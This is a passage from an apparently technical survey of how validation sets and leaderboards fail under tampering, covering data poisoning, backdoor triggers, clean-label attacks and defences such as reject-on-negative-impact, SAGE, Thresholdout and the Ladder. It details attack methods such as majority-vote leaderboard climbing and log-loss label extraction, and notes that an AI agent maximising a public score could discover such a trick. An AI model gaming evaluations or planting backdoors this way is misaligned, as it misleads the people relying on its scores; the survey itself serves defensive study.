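| Training rows copied into validation | The candidates don't depend on the validation examples | Yes, if ε is the share of copies |
| Scorer code | The scorer reports accurately | Only if it miscounts at most a share ε for each candidate |
| Reported score | The scorer reports accurately | No |

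Choosing which examples to include takes more changes than flipping labels but is harder to detect. In the comparison between A and B, the adversary could delete 101 emails that only B got wrong, which leaves B with 499 mistakes and A with 500. Every remaining email is genuine and correctly labeled, so someone checking the labels would find no errors.

An adversary who picks the entire validation set has much more power. From a pool of 100,000 emails on which the filters err at the same rates, they could choose 10,000 that include all 1,000 that only A misclassifies and none that only B misclassifies, and A would look ten points worse. The weights given to examples can also matter. Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, weighted test examples by difficulty and found that the ranking of ten models changed.

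The bound holds when training rows are copied into the validation set, but it may be too weak to help. If a fifth of the validation emails are copies, as in the earlier example of mass mailings, 2ε is 40 percentage points. The bound does not apply when validation rows are copied into the training set, because that changes the candidates themselves.

An adversary with access to the scorer's code isn't limited to a small ε. The proof treats each candidate separately, so it covers a script that skips a few emails on which A crashes. But changing one line can set A's error to zero on every email, and someone who edits the reported score doesn't need the data at all. These two changes are easier to expose than wrong labels, because a second scorer run on the same emails will give a different answer, whereas it will repeat any mistake caused by the labels.

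### When altered rows also enter training

The bound assumes that the adversary can change a candidate model's score but not the model itself. Cross-validation breaks this assumption because every altered row is also used for training. Changing one row may change a model's predictions on thousands of others, so the number of altered rows no longer limits how far a score can move.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, proved how badly selection can fail when the adversary alters the data before the team splits it. They start with a learning program that usually returns a perfect model but sometimes, say one time in twenty, returns a nearly useless one. With clean data, the team can almost always eliminate the bad models by running the program on several separate parts of the data and comparing the resulting models on a held-out part.

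In one construction, the adversary replaces some rows with copies of a special row that encodes a list of every input in the original data. When the training program misfires, it searches its training data for this row and returns a model that is right on the listed inputs and wrong on everything else. This model gets every held-out row right but at least 99% of future cases wrong. Good and bad models therefore tie on validation, so the team picks among them at random and gets a bad one about one time in twenty, the same rate as without testing. All the planted labels are correct, and the construction works for any share of altered rows from 1% to 49%.

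This proves that held-out selection can fail, but it isn't evidence that it often does, because no ordinary learning program reads coded lists out of its data. The proof uses a single split, but cross-validation also takes its training and held-out rows from the same altered pool. Blanc and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping all the trained models and using one at random for each new input, so the error stays close to the program's average. A team that prefers to select one model can set its validation emails aside before outsiders can alter the data. If someone then tampers with those emails alone, the 2ε bound applies.

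### Robust scoring and its limit

The plain average is sensitive to extreme values, and the simplest way to make it less so is to clip each loss. If the team caps log loss at 3 nats, A's loss of 13.8 nats on one email falls to 3, and A keeps its lead. To overturn a lead of 10 nats, the adversary now has to alter at least two emails instead of one, because each can shift the difference between the filters by at most 6 nats. But the team can no longer distinguish a filter that gave the correct label a 5% chance from one that gave it a chance of one in a million.

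A *trimmed mean* takes its limits from the data. The version in *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) uses half of the sample to set a low and a high cutoff, moves any value in the other half that lies beyond a cutoff to that cutoff, and then averages that half. If a share ε of the n values is altered, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is off by at most a constant times σ(√ε + √(ln(1/δ)/n)), where σ is the standard deviation of the clean values. No estimator can improve on this bound, apart from the constant, if the variance is known only to be finite.

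The *median-of-means* divides the sample into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. One altered row can spoil only one block, so the median stays reasonable as long as most blocks are clean. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, require more than twice as many blocks as altered rows. For 51 altered emails out of 10,000, this means at least 103 blocks of at most 97 emails each. They prove that this estimator also achieves the best possible √ε dependence when the variance is finite, but is suboptimal when extreme values are rare.

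Kwon, Lecué and Lerasle (2018), in *A MOM-based ensemble method for robustness, subsampling and hyperparameter tuning*, built a replacement for cross-validation on the same idea. They pointed out that a few bad test rows can lead to a poor final choice even when all the candidates are robust. Their procedure splits the test rows into blocks, compares every pair of candidates by the median difference in their losses across blocks, and picks the candidate with the best worst-case comparison. For regression with squared loss, they guarantee its performance if there are at least three blocks for every bad row. The guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the number of blocks divided by the number of examples. More bad rows require more blocks, so this error also grows with the share of bad rows.

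None of these methods would have stopped the 51 flipped labels from making A lose. When the scorer counts mistakes, every loss is 0 or 1, so the losses on altered examples look like any others. A trimmed mean that discarded the highest 6% of losses would discard every mistake that either filter made and give both a perfect score. The plain average of such losses is already within ε of its clean value, so a robust estimator can improve on it only a little.

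The remaining bias can't be removed because an altered sample can look exactly like a clean sample from a different distribution. Suppose filter A's true error is 5%, and an adversary changes 0.5% of the emails so that its measured error is 5.5%. A filter whose true error is 5.5% would produce the same results on unaltered emails. Any formula that corrected A's measured error to 5% would also wrongly report 5% for the second filter.

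Lugosi and Mendelson use the same reasoning for losses of any size. If a model's loss is 10 nats on 0.4% of emails and almost zero on the rest, its true average loss is about 0.04 nats. An adversary who replaces the 40 or so high-loss emails in a sample of 10,000 can make the model's losses look like those of a model without this weakness. Altering 0.4% of the rows then hides nearly the whole loss, which is why the unavoidable error for unbounded losses can be of order √ε instead of ε.

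A team can do better only with information that the adversary couldn't alter, and even unlabelled data helps. Blanc proved that when the adversary can change whole examples, a large enough sample of trustworthy unlabelled emails lowers the best achievable error of a randomised rule from 1.5ε to ε. These emails show how common each kind of message is, so the adversary can no longer misrepresent that. The error of ε remains because the emails don't show which messages customers want.

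## Validation data as the trusted check on poisoned training data, from 2006

Security researchers usually assumed that the defender had some data that no adversary could alter. They worried about the training set, which outsiders can often influence. A spam filter learns from mail that spammers send, and an image classifier may learn from pictures that strangers post on the web. *Data poisoning* means deliberately changing data to make a learning system go wrong. In most early work on it, attackers poisoned the training set, and the defender used a small clean set to detect the poison or limit the damage.

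*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) separated attacks that influence training from attacks that only probe a finished model. Its running example was a system that learns to distinguish hostile network traffic from normal traffic. To detect corrupted training, the paper proposed a "special test set" of known intrusions, variants of them, and random points that resemble them. If the trained system missed an unusually large share of these, that could be a sign of tampering. The paper also proposed *regularization*, which penalizes complex models and so reduces each training example's influence on the result. It described both defences as speculative. The special test set works as a check only if the attacker can't alter it.

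### Reject on negative impact

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested an attack and a defence on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score that depends on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. In their *dictionary attack*, the attacker sends emails that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels these emails as spam, and the next round of training raises the spam score of every word in them. When attack emails made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The attack emails were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

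The defence, *reject on negative impact*, tests each new email before the filter trains on it:

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random from the pool of mail already collected for training.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and a second on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Run both filters on the validation emails and count how many more mistakes the second one makes.
4. Repeat with five separate draws, average the results, and discard the new email if it does significant harm.

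In a preliminary test, each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values flagged every attack email and none of the 120 ordinary ones.

The validation emails came from the same pool as the training emails, so the defence needed that pool to be clean. If 1% of the pool had already been attack emails, about 18% of the 20-email training sets would have contained at least one, and adding another to those sets would probably have done less visible harm. Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that needed no clean data. It split the poisoned training set in half, trained on one half, and used the other to reset the scores at which the filter labels a message spam. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter marked almost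 all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails were only 1% of the total.

Reject on negative impact failed against a narrower attack. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid might send the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the rival's name and products. When the attacker sent 300 such emails and correctly guessed 30% of the words, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the target messages. The defence couldn't distinguish these emails from ordinary spam, because they harmed one future message that was not among the validation emails.

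### Poisoning as a two-level problem

A dictionary attack relies on a guess about which words matter. An attacker who knows the learning procedure can instead calculate which training examples would do the most damage. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, did this for a widely used kind of classifier, and later work extended the method to others. The attacker chooses a set of poisoned examples D_p to solve

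maximise L(D_val, w\*) over D_p, where w\* minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w) over w.

Here L is the average loss, D_tr is the clean part of the training set, D_val is a clean validation set, and w is the model's parameters. The problem has two levels because the attacker can't set w directly and has to predict the result of the victim's usual training on the poisoned data. The attack requires write access to the training set and read access to the validation set or a similar sample.

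The attacker usually starts with copies of real training examples and flips their labels. To decide how to change their features, the attacker calculates how the validation loss depends on the trained parameters and how those parameters depend on each poisoned feature. The second calculation takes a lot of computation because it involves the whole training run, so a common shortcut is to train for a limited number of steps and then work backwards through them, adding up each feature's effect. The attacker moves the features slightly in the direction that raises the validation loss, retrains, and repeats. This finds a strong attack but not necessarily the strongest one.

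The formulation is still standard. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses it, targeting a validation set to do general damage and a chosen group of examples for narrower aims. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), an attacker more than doubled a regression model's error on 100 untouched validation examples, even though changes to the training data were limited to 3% of the size of the recorded outcomes. Error also rose on 300 test examples that the attacker had not used.

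### Tuning a model while it is under attack

A victim with a clean validation set can use it to measure the damage from poisoning and to choose hyperparameters that make the model harder to poison. Earlier studies had treated hyperparameters as fixed. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) argued in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* that this made learning systems look more vulnerable than they were.

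They studied the hyperparameter λ, which sets the strength of regularization. The victim adds (e^λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, which pulls the parameters towards zero. In a small example with 32 training points, one poisoned point moved the boundary between the two classes a long way when there was no penalty, but only slightly when λ was about 3. The best λ was much larger when the poisoned point was placed where it could do more harm. But a large λ makes the model worse when there is no attack, so the victim can't just always use a large value.

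The new formulation lets both sides respond. The attacker adjusts D_p to raise the loss on the trusted validation set, while the victim adjusts λ to lower it:

minimise over λ, maximise over D_p: L(D_val, w\*).

In the 2021 experiments, the victim used logistic regression to separate two classes of image in each of three data sets: the digits 0 and 8 in MNIST, T-shirts and pullovers in Fashion-MNIST, and dogs and fish in ImageNet. Each task had 512 training examples and 171 trusted validation examples, and the attacker poisoned up to 16.6% of the training set. The test error rose steeply when the victim had chosen λ by cross-validation on clean data before the attack, but much less when it chose λ on the trusted set during the attack. With no attack, the λ chosen on the trusted set gave as low an error as the one chosen on clean data.

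Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023). They used 5,000 training examples per task, with up to 35% of them poisoned, and tested small neural networks as well as logistic regression. The trusted sets had 500 examples for the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tasks and 1,000 for telling aeroplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. The pattern was the same, and regularization helped the neural networks more. As the share of poison grew, the chosen λ rose and then levelled off.

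A larger trusted validation set did not always help the victim, because the attacker could read it too. Without regularization, larger validation sets led to higher test errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Poison tuned to a small set partly overfits to those examples, so it does less harm on other data. When the victim tuned λ, test errors were lower with smaller validation sets on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but with larger ones on CIFAR-10.

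These experiments gave the attacker complete knowledge of the victim's system, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call unrealistic in most cases. But the experiments didn't let the attacker change the trusted examples. If the attacker could change those too, the earlier 2t + 2ε bound would limit how much worse the chosen model could be than the best candidate, but the poisoned training data would already have damaged all the candidates.

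### When the clean set isn't clean

By the early 2020s many defences relied on a *clean base set*, a small set of examples that the defender assumes nobody has tampered with. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five of these defences by putting some poisoned examples into the base set of each.

Four of the five deal with *backdoors*. To plant one, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. The fifth, MW-Net, trains a model on data in which 20% of the labels are wrong.

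| Defence and its purpose | Poison in base set | Measure | Result with clean base set | Result with poisoned base set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector: find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD: find models with backdoors | 10 of 1,000 | AUC (50% is guessing) | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 12.58% | 81.82% |
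| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| MW-Net: train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Test accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. Attack success is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. It was 97.4% with no defence.

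Zeng and colleagues conclude that all five defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% of poison in the base set, but their table only partly supports this. Two of the defences failed at exactly 1% and one at 0.8%, but the base set contained 3% poison for Neural Cleanse and 20% for MW-Net. Even at that level, MW-Net did better than the 69.99% accuracy of training with no defence.

Still, the first three results are much worse than 1% of altered examples could cause in a validation set used only for scoring, where the bound adds at most two percentage points. The bound doesn't apply to a defence that trains on its base set. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse, for example, put triggers on some of the base images and continue training the suspect model on the set, so that it unlearns the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. If the base set contains poisoned examples, the model relearns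 the link. Zeng and colleagues attribute I-BAU's greater sensitivity to the fact that it puts triggers on fewer images.

Some defences are less fragile and can tolerate a little poison in the trusted set. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) had an AUC of 98.4% with a clean trusted set, 97.9% when 1% of the set carried the same trigger as the attack, and 93.1% at 5%. One variant's AUC fell further, from 99.7% to 87.8%. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference. These figures are for one attack on CIFAR-10.

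Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people could pick out a clean base set by eye. Inspectors were good at spotting poisoned images with wrong labels, though they missed some. They did little better than chance with *clean-label* attacks, in which the attacker changes an image slightly but keeps its correct label. Several automatic methods for picking the set did worse than random selection on some attacks.

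Meta-Sift looks for the split of the data that gives the highest loss when a model trains on one part and is tested on the other. The idea is that poisoned examples follow a different distribution from clean ones, so a model trained only on clean data will do badly on them. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight, adjusts the weights by gradient steps, and keeps the examples that look cleanest. The selected sets contained no poison under a wide range of attacks. But the method depends on the poison being statistically different from the clean data, and a new attack could be designed to avoid that.

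According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), the success of defences that act before or during training still depends strongly on what the defender can access, including trusted validation sets. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) considers most training-time defences largely ineffective against clean-label attacks and stealthy backdoors.

### Learning from known poison

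*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the large base set with 22 expert-checked examples. In its main experiments on CIFAR-10, 20 are clean, two from each of the ten classes, and two are known to be poisoned. Earlier defences would have discarded the two poisoned images, which show what the attack looks like.

SAGE first trains a network on a separate collection of images, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together. It then gives each unchecked training image i the score

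ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ),

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and checked image j, gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much the closest matches count. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 0.09. SAGE removes any image that scores 0.5 or more. It fits nothing to the 22 examples, so it can't overfit them.

Han and colleagues tested three clean-label attacks that each used 500 poisoned images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, to make the model misclassify one chosen image. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence, depending on the attack and its strength, and in at most 5% with the SAGE defence. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set, though a third to a half of the images it removed were clean. In one setting, a rival defence, EPIC,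 also held the attack's success rate to 5%, but it discarded about 20,000 images, compared with SAGE's 900. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images but still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

The defense was less effective against clean-label backdoors. It cut the success rate of the Narcissus attack from 91% to 13%, but three versions of another attack, Wicked Oddities, still worked on 27%, 34% and 46% of images, down from about 90% or more.

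SAGE no longer needs a large set of pure examples, but its 20 clean examples must all be clean. Han and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test what happens if one of the 20 is poisoned. The two poisoned examples SAGE needs may also be hard to find. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert who inspects them at random must examine about 200 on average to find two, and must catch changes that people usually miss. Attackers could also make their poisoned images less alike, so that two examples reveal less about the rest. Han and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

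### What clean validation can't detect

Even a clean validation set can miss an attack on inputs it doesn't contain. In the SAGE backdoor experiments, the undefended models classified about 95% of ordinary test images correctly, but the trigger caused errors at least 89% of the time. A team that checked only accuracy on ordinary images would have had no reason to suspect these models.

The guarantee for held-out data covers only average error, so this doesn't contradict it. If images with the trigger make up one in a million of the population, misclassifying all of them adds one in a million to the true error. A larger validation set would only measure the low average more precisely. The 2008 attack on a single future email went undetected for the same reason.

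He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Poisoning*, designed an attack that needs no trigger. It leaves the model reasonably accurate on ordinary images but makes it fail when an image changes slightly. The attacker trains a model to work on both the original and the poisoned images, then adjusts the poison so that the loss stays low at each image but curves upwards more sharply around it, and repeats both steps. A small change to the image, whether deliberate or accidental, then raises the loss much more than it otherwise would.

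The attack changed each colour value in the training images by at most 3 steps out of 255. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 72% whether it trained on clean or poisoned images. But after poisoned training, the smallest change that would make it misclassify an image was on average 0.09% of the image's size, down from 0.28%. On CIFAR-10, poisoning reduced VGG16's accuracy on images with random noise from 80% to 45%. When an attacker could change each colour value in a test image by one step, poisoning reduced accuracy from 65% to 14%.

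He and colleagues describe the clean and poisoned models as almost equally accurate. That is true for Tiny ImageNet, where they differed by at most one point. But VGG16's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 89% to 75%, and the other networks they tested on CIFAR-10 lost five points. A team that knew what accuracy to expect from clean data could easily detect a 14-point drop with a validation set of a few thousand images. A team that had only the poisoned training set might conclude that the task was hard, because every candidate model it trained would be less accurate.

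The team could add noise to copies of its validation images and score the candidates on those too, which should expose this weakness. It would still have to decide how much accuracy on ordinary images to give up for robustness. In experiments by He and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data with a method that flattens the loss around each image was more robust than one trained normally on clean data. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 71%, compared with 76% for the poisoned model with no defence, so a team that chose by clean validation accuracy would have kept the vulnerable model.

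## What repeated queries do to a held-out set, from 2014

A validation set can become misleading even if nobody reads or changes it. The engineer who uploaded 400 spam filters overnight saw only their scores. The clean bound would apply with k = 400 if she had written all the filters beforehand. But if she studies each score before building the next filter and keeps every change that seems to help, she will keep some that help only on these particular emails. As those changes accumulate, the validation error falls further than the true error. This is called *adaptive overfitting*.

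The clean bound fails here because it applies only to a fixed list of candidates. Say she submits 100 filters, one after another, to a scorer with 10,000 emails. The first filter doesn't depend on the emails, but the second depends on the first score, which can take 10,001 values. That allows up to 10,001 possible second filters and up to 10,001² possible third ones. She submits only 100 filters, but the validation emails influence which 100, so the union bound has to cover every filter she might have submitted. There are about 10,001⁹⁹ of these, which raises the margin t from 2.0 percentage points to 21. The margin now grows roughly with the square root of k, the number of filters submitted, instead of the square root of k's logarithm.

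That calculation gives an upper limit on the damage, and most engineers would cause far less. Theorists began to study the problem formally in 2014 and soon found a simple way to cause damage of about this size.

### A high score from random guesses

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, gives contestants the held-out inputs but not the labels. Contestants submit lists of predicted labels. Kaggle scores each list on some of the examples for a public leaderboard, and uses the rest for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described how a contestant could climb such a leaderboard without looking at the inputs at all. For a task with two classes, the attack has three steps:

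1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each example, take a majority vote among the kept lists, and submit the result.

Suppose the leaderboard uses n = 4,000 labels. A random list gets 2,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The kept lists get about 2,025 right, so each is correct on a given label about 50.6% of the time. One such list is barely better than chance, but a majority vote among many of them is much more accurate. After 400 submissions, about 200 lists remain, and their majority vote scores about 57%, compared with about 52% for the best single list. After 1,600 submissions, the majority vote scores about 64%.

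The true accuracy is still 50%, because the scores carry no information about labels outside the set. Blum and Hardt proved that with probability at least 2/3 the false gain is at least a constant times √(k/n). That minimum doubles with four times as many submissions and halves with a set four times as large. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so using the feedback once is enough to push the false gain past the bound for submissions chosen without it.

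They tested the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard, and averaged five runs. The final list scored well above chance on the 4,000 and close to 50% on the other 8,000. The attacker didn't need to know which labels counted. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but the attack works despite errors of up to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels that count. That is 1.6 percentage points here, and Kaggle's rounding would protect only a set of more than ten billion labels.

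Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, made the attack more efficient by reversing every label in a list that scored below 50%, instead of discarding the list. On a leaderboard with 1,000 labels, the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

### An honest analyst with the same problem

The same thing can happen to someone following a common routine. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 features. The features and labels were random, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate.

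To be careful, the analyst kept a feature only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and held-out sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. From these she took the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set and let each one vote on the label. The resulting classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, and the two accuracies matched because she had used both sets to choose the features. Cross-validation wouldn't have solved the problem, since she would still have chosen the features and tested the final classifier on the same data.

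Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, *Thresholdout*, that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. She can do anything she likes with the training set. When she wants to check the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy or a feature's correlation with the label, Thresholdout does the following:

1. Compute the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold T, plus some random noise, return the training average.
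3. Otherwise, return the held-out average plus random noise, and deduct one from a budget B.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

In the first case, the analyst learns only that the two averages are close, and in the second, the noise hides the influence of individual examples. Together these rules make Thresholdout *differentially private*, which means changing one held-out example barely changes the probability of any series of answers. A classifier built from the answers therefore can't depend much on any one held-out example, and Dwork and colleagues showed that its held-out average must then stay close to its true average.

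In one simulation, Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, reported the useless classifier's accuracy as within about four percentage points of 50%. In a second simulation, where 20 of the features carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The formal guarantee covers m queries, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until B of the queries have overfitted the training set by more than τ/2. This requires a held-out set of size

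n ≥ C · (ln(m/β)/τ²) · min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))},

where C is a constant. The number of queries appears only inside logarithms, as it does for a fixed list. The analyst can therefore ask a number of questions that is exponential in n, provided that B grows more slowly than n².

The constant is very large, though. For 100 queries, a tolerance of 5 points, a 5% chance of failure and B = 10, the proof requires about 55 million held-out examples. A fixed list of 100 candidates would need about 1,700. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulations than the proof requires, and said they hadn't meant the proof's values to be used directly. The simulations are evidence that Thresholdout can work with 10,000 examples, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

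### The Ladder

A competition can use a simpler method, because its leaderboard only has to show each team's best score. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the *Ladder*, stores the lowest error published so far for a team and compares each new submission's error with it. If the new error is lower by more than a margin η, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old figure, so the team can't tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse.

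The proof counts possible histories, as in the example of the engineer's 100 filters. When η is 5 points, the published error can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions the team makes. The rest of the replies can be reconstructed from which submissions improved the published error and the new score each time. This leaves far fewer possible histories than exact scores would, so the union bound can cover them.

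With the best choice of η, after k submissions scored on n held-out examples, the published figure differs from the true error of the team's best submission by at most a constant times (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). For 10,000 held-out examples, this bound is about 15 points after 100 submissions and about 17 after 10,000. If the leaderboard publishes exact scores, the same kind of argument gives a bound of 21 points after 100 submissions and no useful bound after 10,000. The Ladder's margins are still too wide to separate close competitors, but they hardly widen as submissions accumulate. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can reduce the worst-case error below the order of √(ln k/n), even if the contestants fix their submissions in advance.

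In the experiment with random labels, Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to the Ladder by voting only among lists that had improved the published score. The score the Ladder published stayed within the range expected from chance. Each improvement makes the next one harder to reach by guessing, so the number of lists in the vote grows only in proportion to ln k, where k is the number of lists submitted.

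They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and the few changes among the top ten weren't statistically significant. This suggests that using the Ladder would have little effect on honest contestants' rankings, although they would get less feedback.

For these experiments Blum and Hardt used a version with no η to choose. It publishes a score only if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between the new and old losses. They described this test as mainly heuristic, and Zheng found a way around it. The attacker submits a list that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero in each new submission. If both changed predictions are now correct, the error falls by 2/n. Because only two predictions changed,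 s is small and the required improvement is only about 1.4/n. The leaderboard therefore publishes the new score, which confirms the two labels, and the attacker moves on to another pair. The version with a fixed η doesn't have this weakness.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) showed that adding randomness to the Ladder reduces its error from the order of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. Any further improvement would also advance the harder problem of estimating the error of every submission, where progress had stalled.

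### Hard limits and extra accounts

Hardt and Ullman (2014) and Steinke and Ullman (2014) considered an adversary who knows the true population and can therefore tell which part of each answer comes from the particular sample. According to Dwork and colleagues' summary of the results, no efficient algorithm with a set of n examples can accurately answer more than about n² queries from such an adversary, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Slower algorithms can answer many more, but they take too long to be practical. For 10,000 examples, n² is 100 million, though the result describes how the limit grows with n and doesn't give an exact ceiling for any one set.

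Thresholdout and the Ladder don't contradict this, because neither guarantees an accurate answer to every query. Thresholdout stops after B corrections, and the Ladder gives no estimate for a submission that doesn't improve on the previous best.

The Ladder's guarantee also assumes that each contestant has one account, since a contestant with several can learn from the replies to all of them. Zheng extended the theorem to M accounts and found that the error bound grows as the cube root of M ln k/n. Eight accounts therefore double the bound, while eight times as many submissions from one account barely change it. A contestant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, in which case the Ladder gives no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard.

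Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks doesn't help either. In another of Zheng's attacks, the attacker submits a guess at the labels from one account, flips one label, and submits the new list from the other. Whichever account ranks higher has the right label. The attacker repeats this for each label, alternating between the accounts, until every label is right. As a different defence, Blum and Hardt had suggested running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that it wouldn't matter who owned an account.

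### Why ordinary reuse did so little harm

If researchers behaved like these attackers, the most popular benchmarks would have stopped being informative long ago. Hundreds of published results use the same 50,000 ImageNet images, whose labels researchers could download, and the tuning behind those results probably involved thousands more queries.

To measure the effect of repeated queries, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 images.

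Adaptive overfitting doesn't explain these large drops well. If years of reuse had caused them, newer models should have gained more accuracy on the old images than on the new ones. Instead, each gain on the old images came with a larger gain on the new ones, and the models' ranking stayed mostly the same. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. That would violate the assumption about the population, not the assumption that candidates don't depend on the held-out data.

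Kaggle offers a cleaner test because the public and final scores come from the same pool of examples. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two rankings in more than one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The photo competition that Blum and Hardt studied had 200 teams, with 3,600 examples for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking. The leading submissions tended to have slightly higher errors on the public examples than on the final ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, but the difference was within the range of chance.

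There are several plausible explanations. Blum and Hardt pointed out that an analyst who uses the held-out set only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the Ladder algorithm. She ignores the small differences in score that the attack exploits.

Repeated queries also do less damage to a held-out set when the models are similar. The best submissions to the photo competition got roughly the same examples wrong, so the contest's 1,785 submissions represented far fewer distinct ideas. In the random-guess attack, the lists of guesses have nothing in common, so each one reveals something new about the labels.

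Random guessing is much less effective on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than on a task with two classes. A random list gets about 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 labels right, with a standard deviation of about 7. A list that beats chance is typically right on only five or six extra images, so its score gives very little information about any particular label.

These studies show what typical researchers and contestants did, which is useful to a team that trusts its own engineers. They can't show that a held-out set would survive a deliberate attack, because an attacker would use small differences in score instead of ignoring them, and would make her submissions as unlike one another as possible. Kaggle's contestants also had little reason to attack the public leaderboard, since a separate set of labels decided the prizes. One attacker among hundreds of teams would also hardly affect a comparison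 of whole rankings.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes an attack on a Kaggle competition in cervical cancer screening. The competition was scored by log loss, which reveals much more about the labels than a count of mistakes does. An attacker can choose the predicted probabilities for four images so that different labels would change the total loss by 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, and give every class equal probability for the other images so that their labels have no effect. The total then reveals all four labels at once. The attack reached a perfect score and fourth place out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard. That stage was mostly for information, so the result didn't threaten the final ranking. But a company that used such a score to choose a model would have been badly misled, and an AI agent set to maximise a public score could find a similar method without anyone intending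 it.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The dispute over reuse extended to language models in April 2025, when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes, let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers sampled the site's comparisons between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on Chatbot Arena.

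The problem here is the older one, that the best-scoring of several variants has an inflated score. A reader who sees one published rating doesn't know that 27 variants were tested. The majority-vote attack doesn't apply, because it relies on scoring predictions against one fixed set of labels, and here new visitors vote on each variant.

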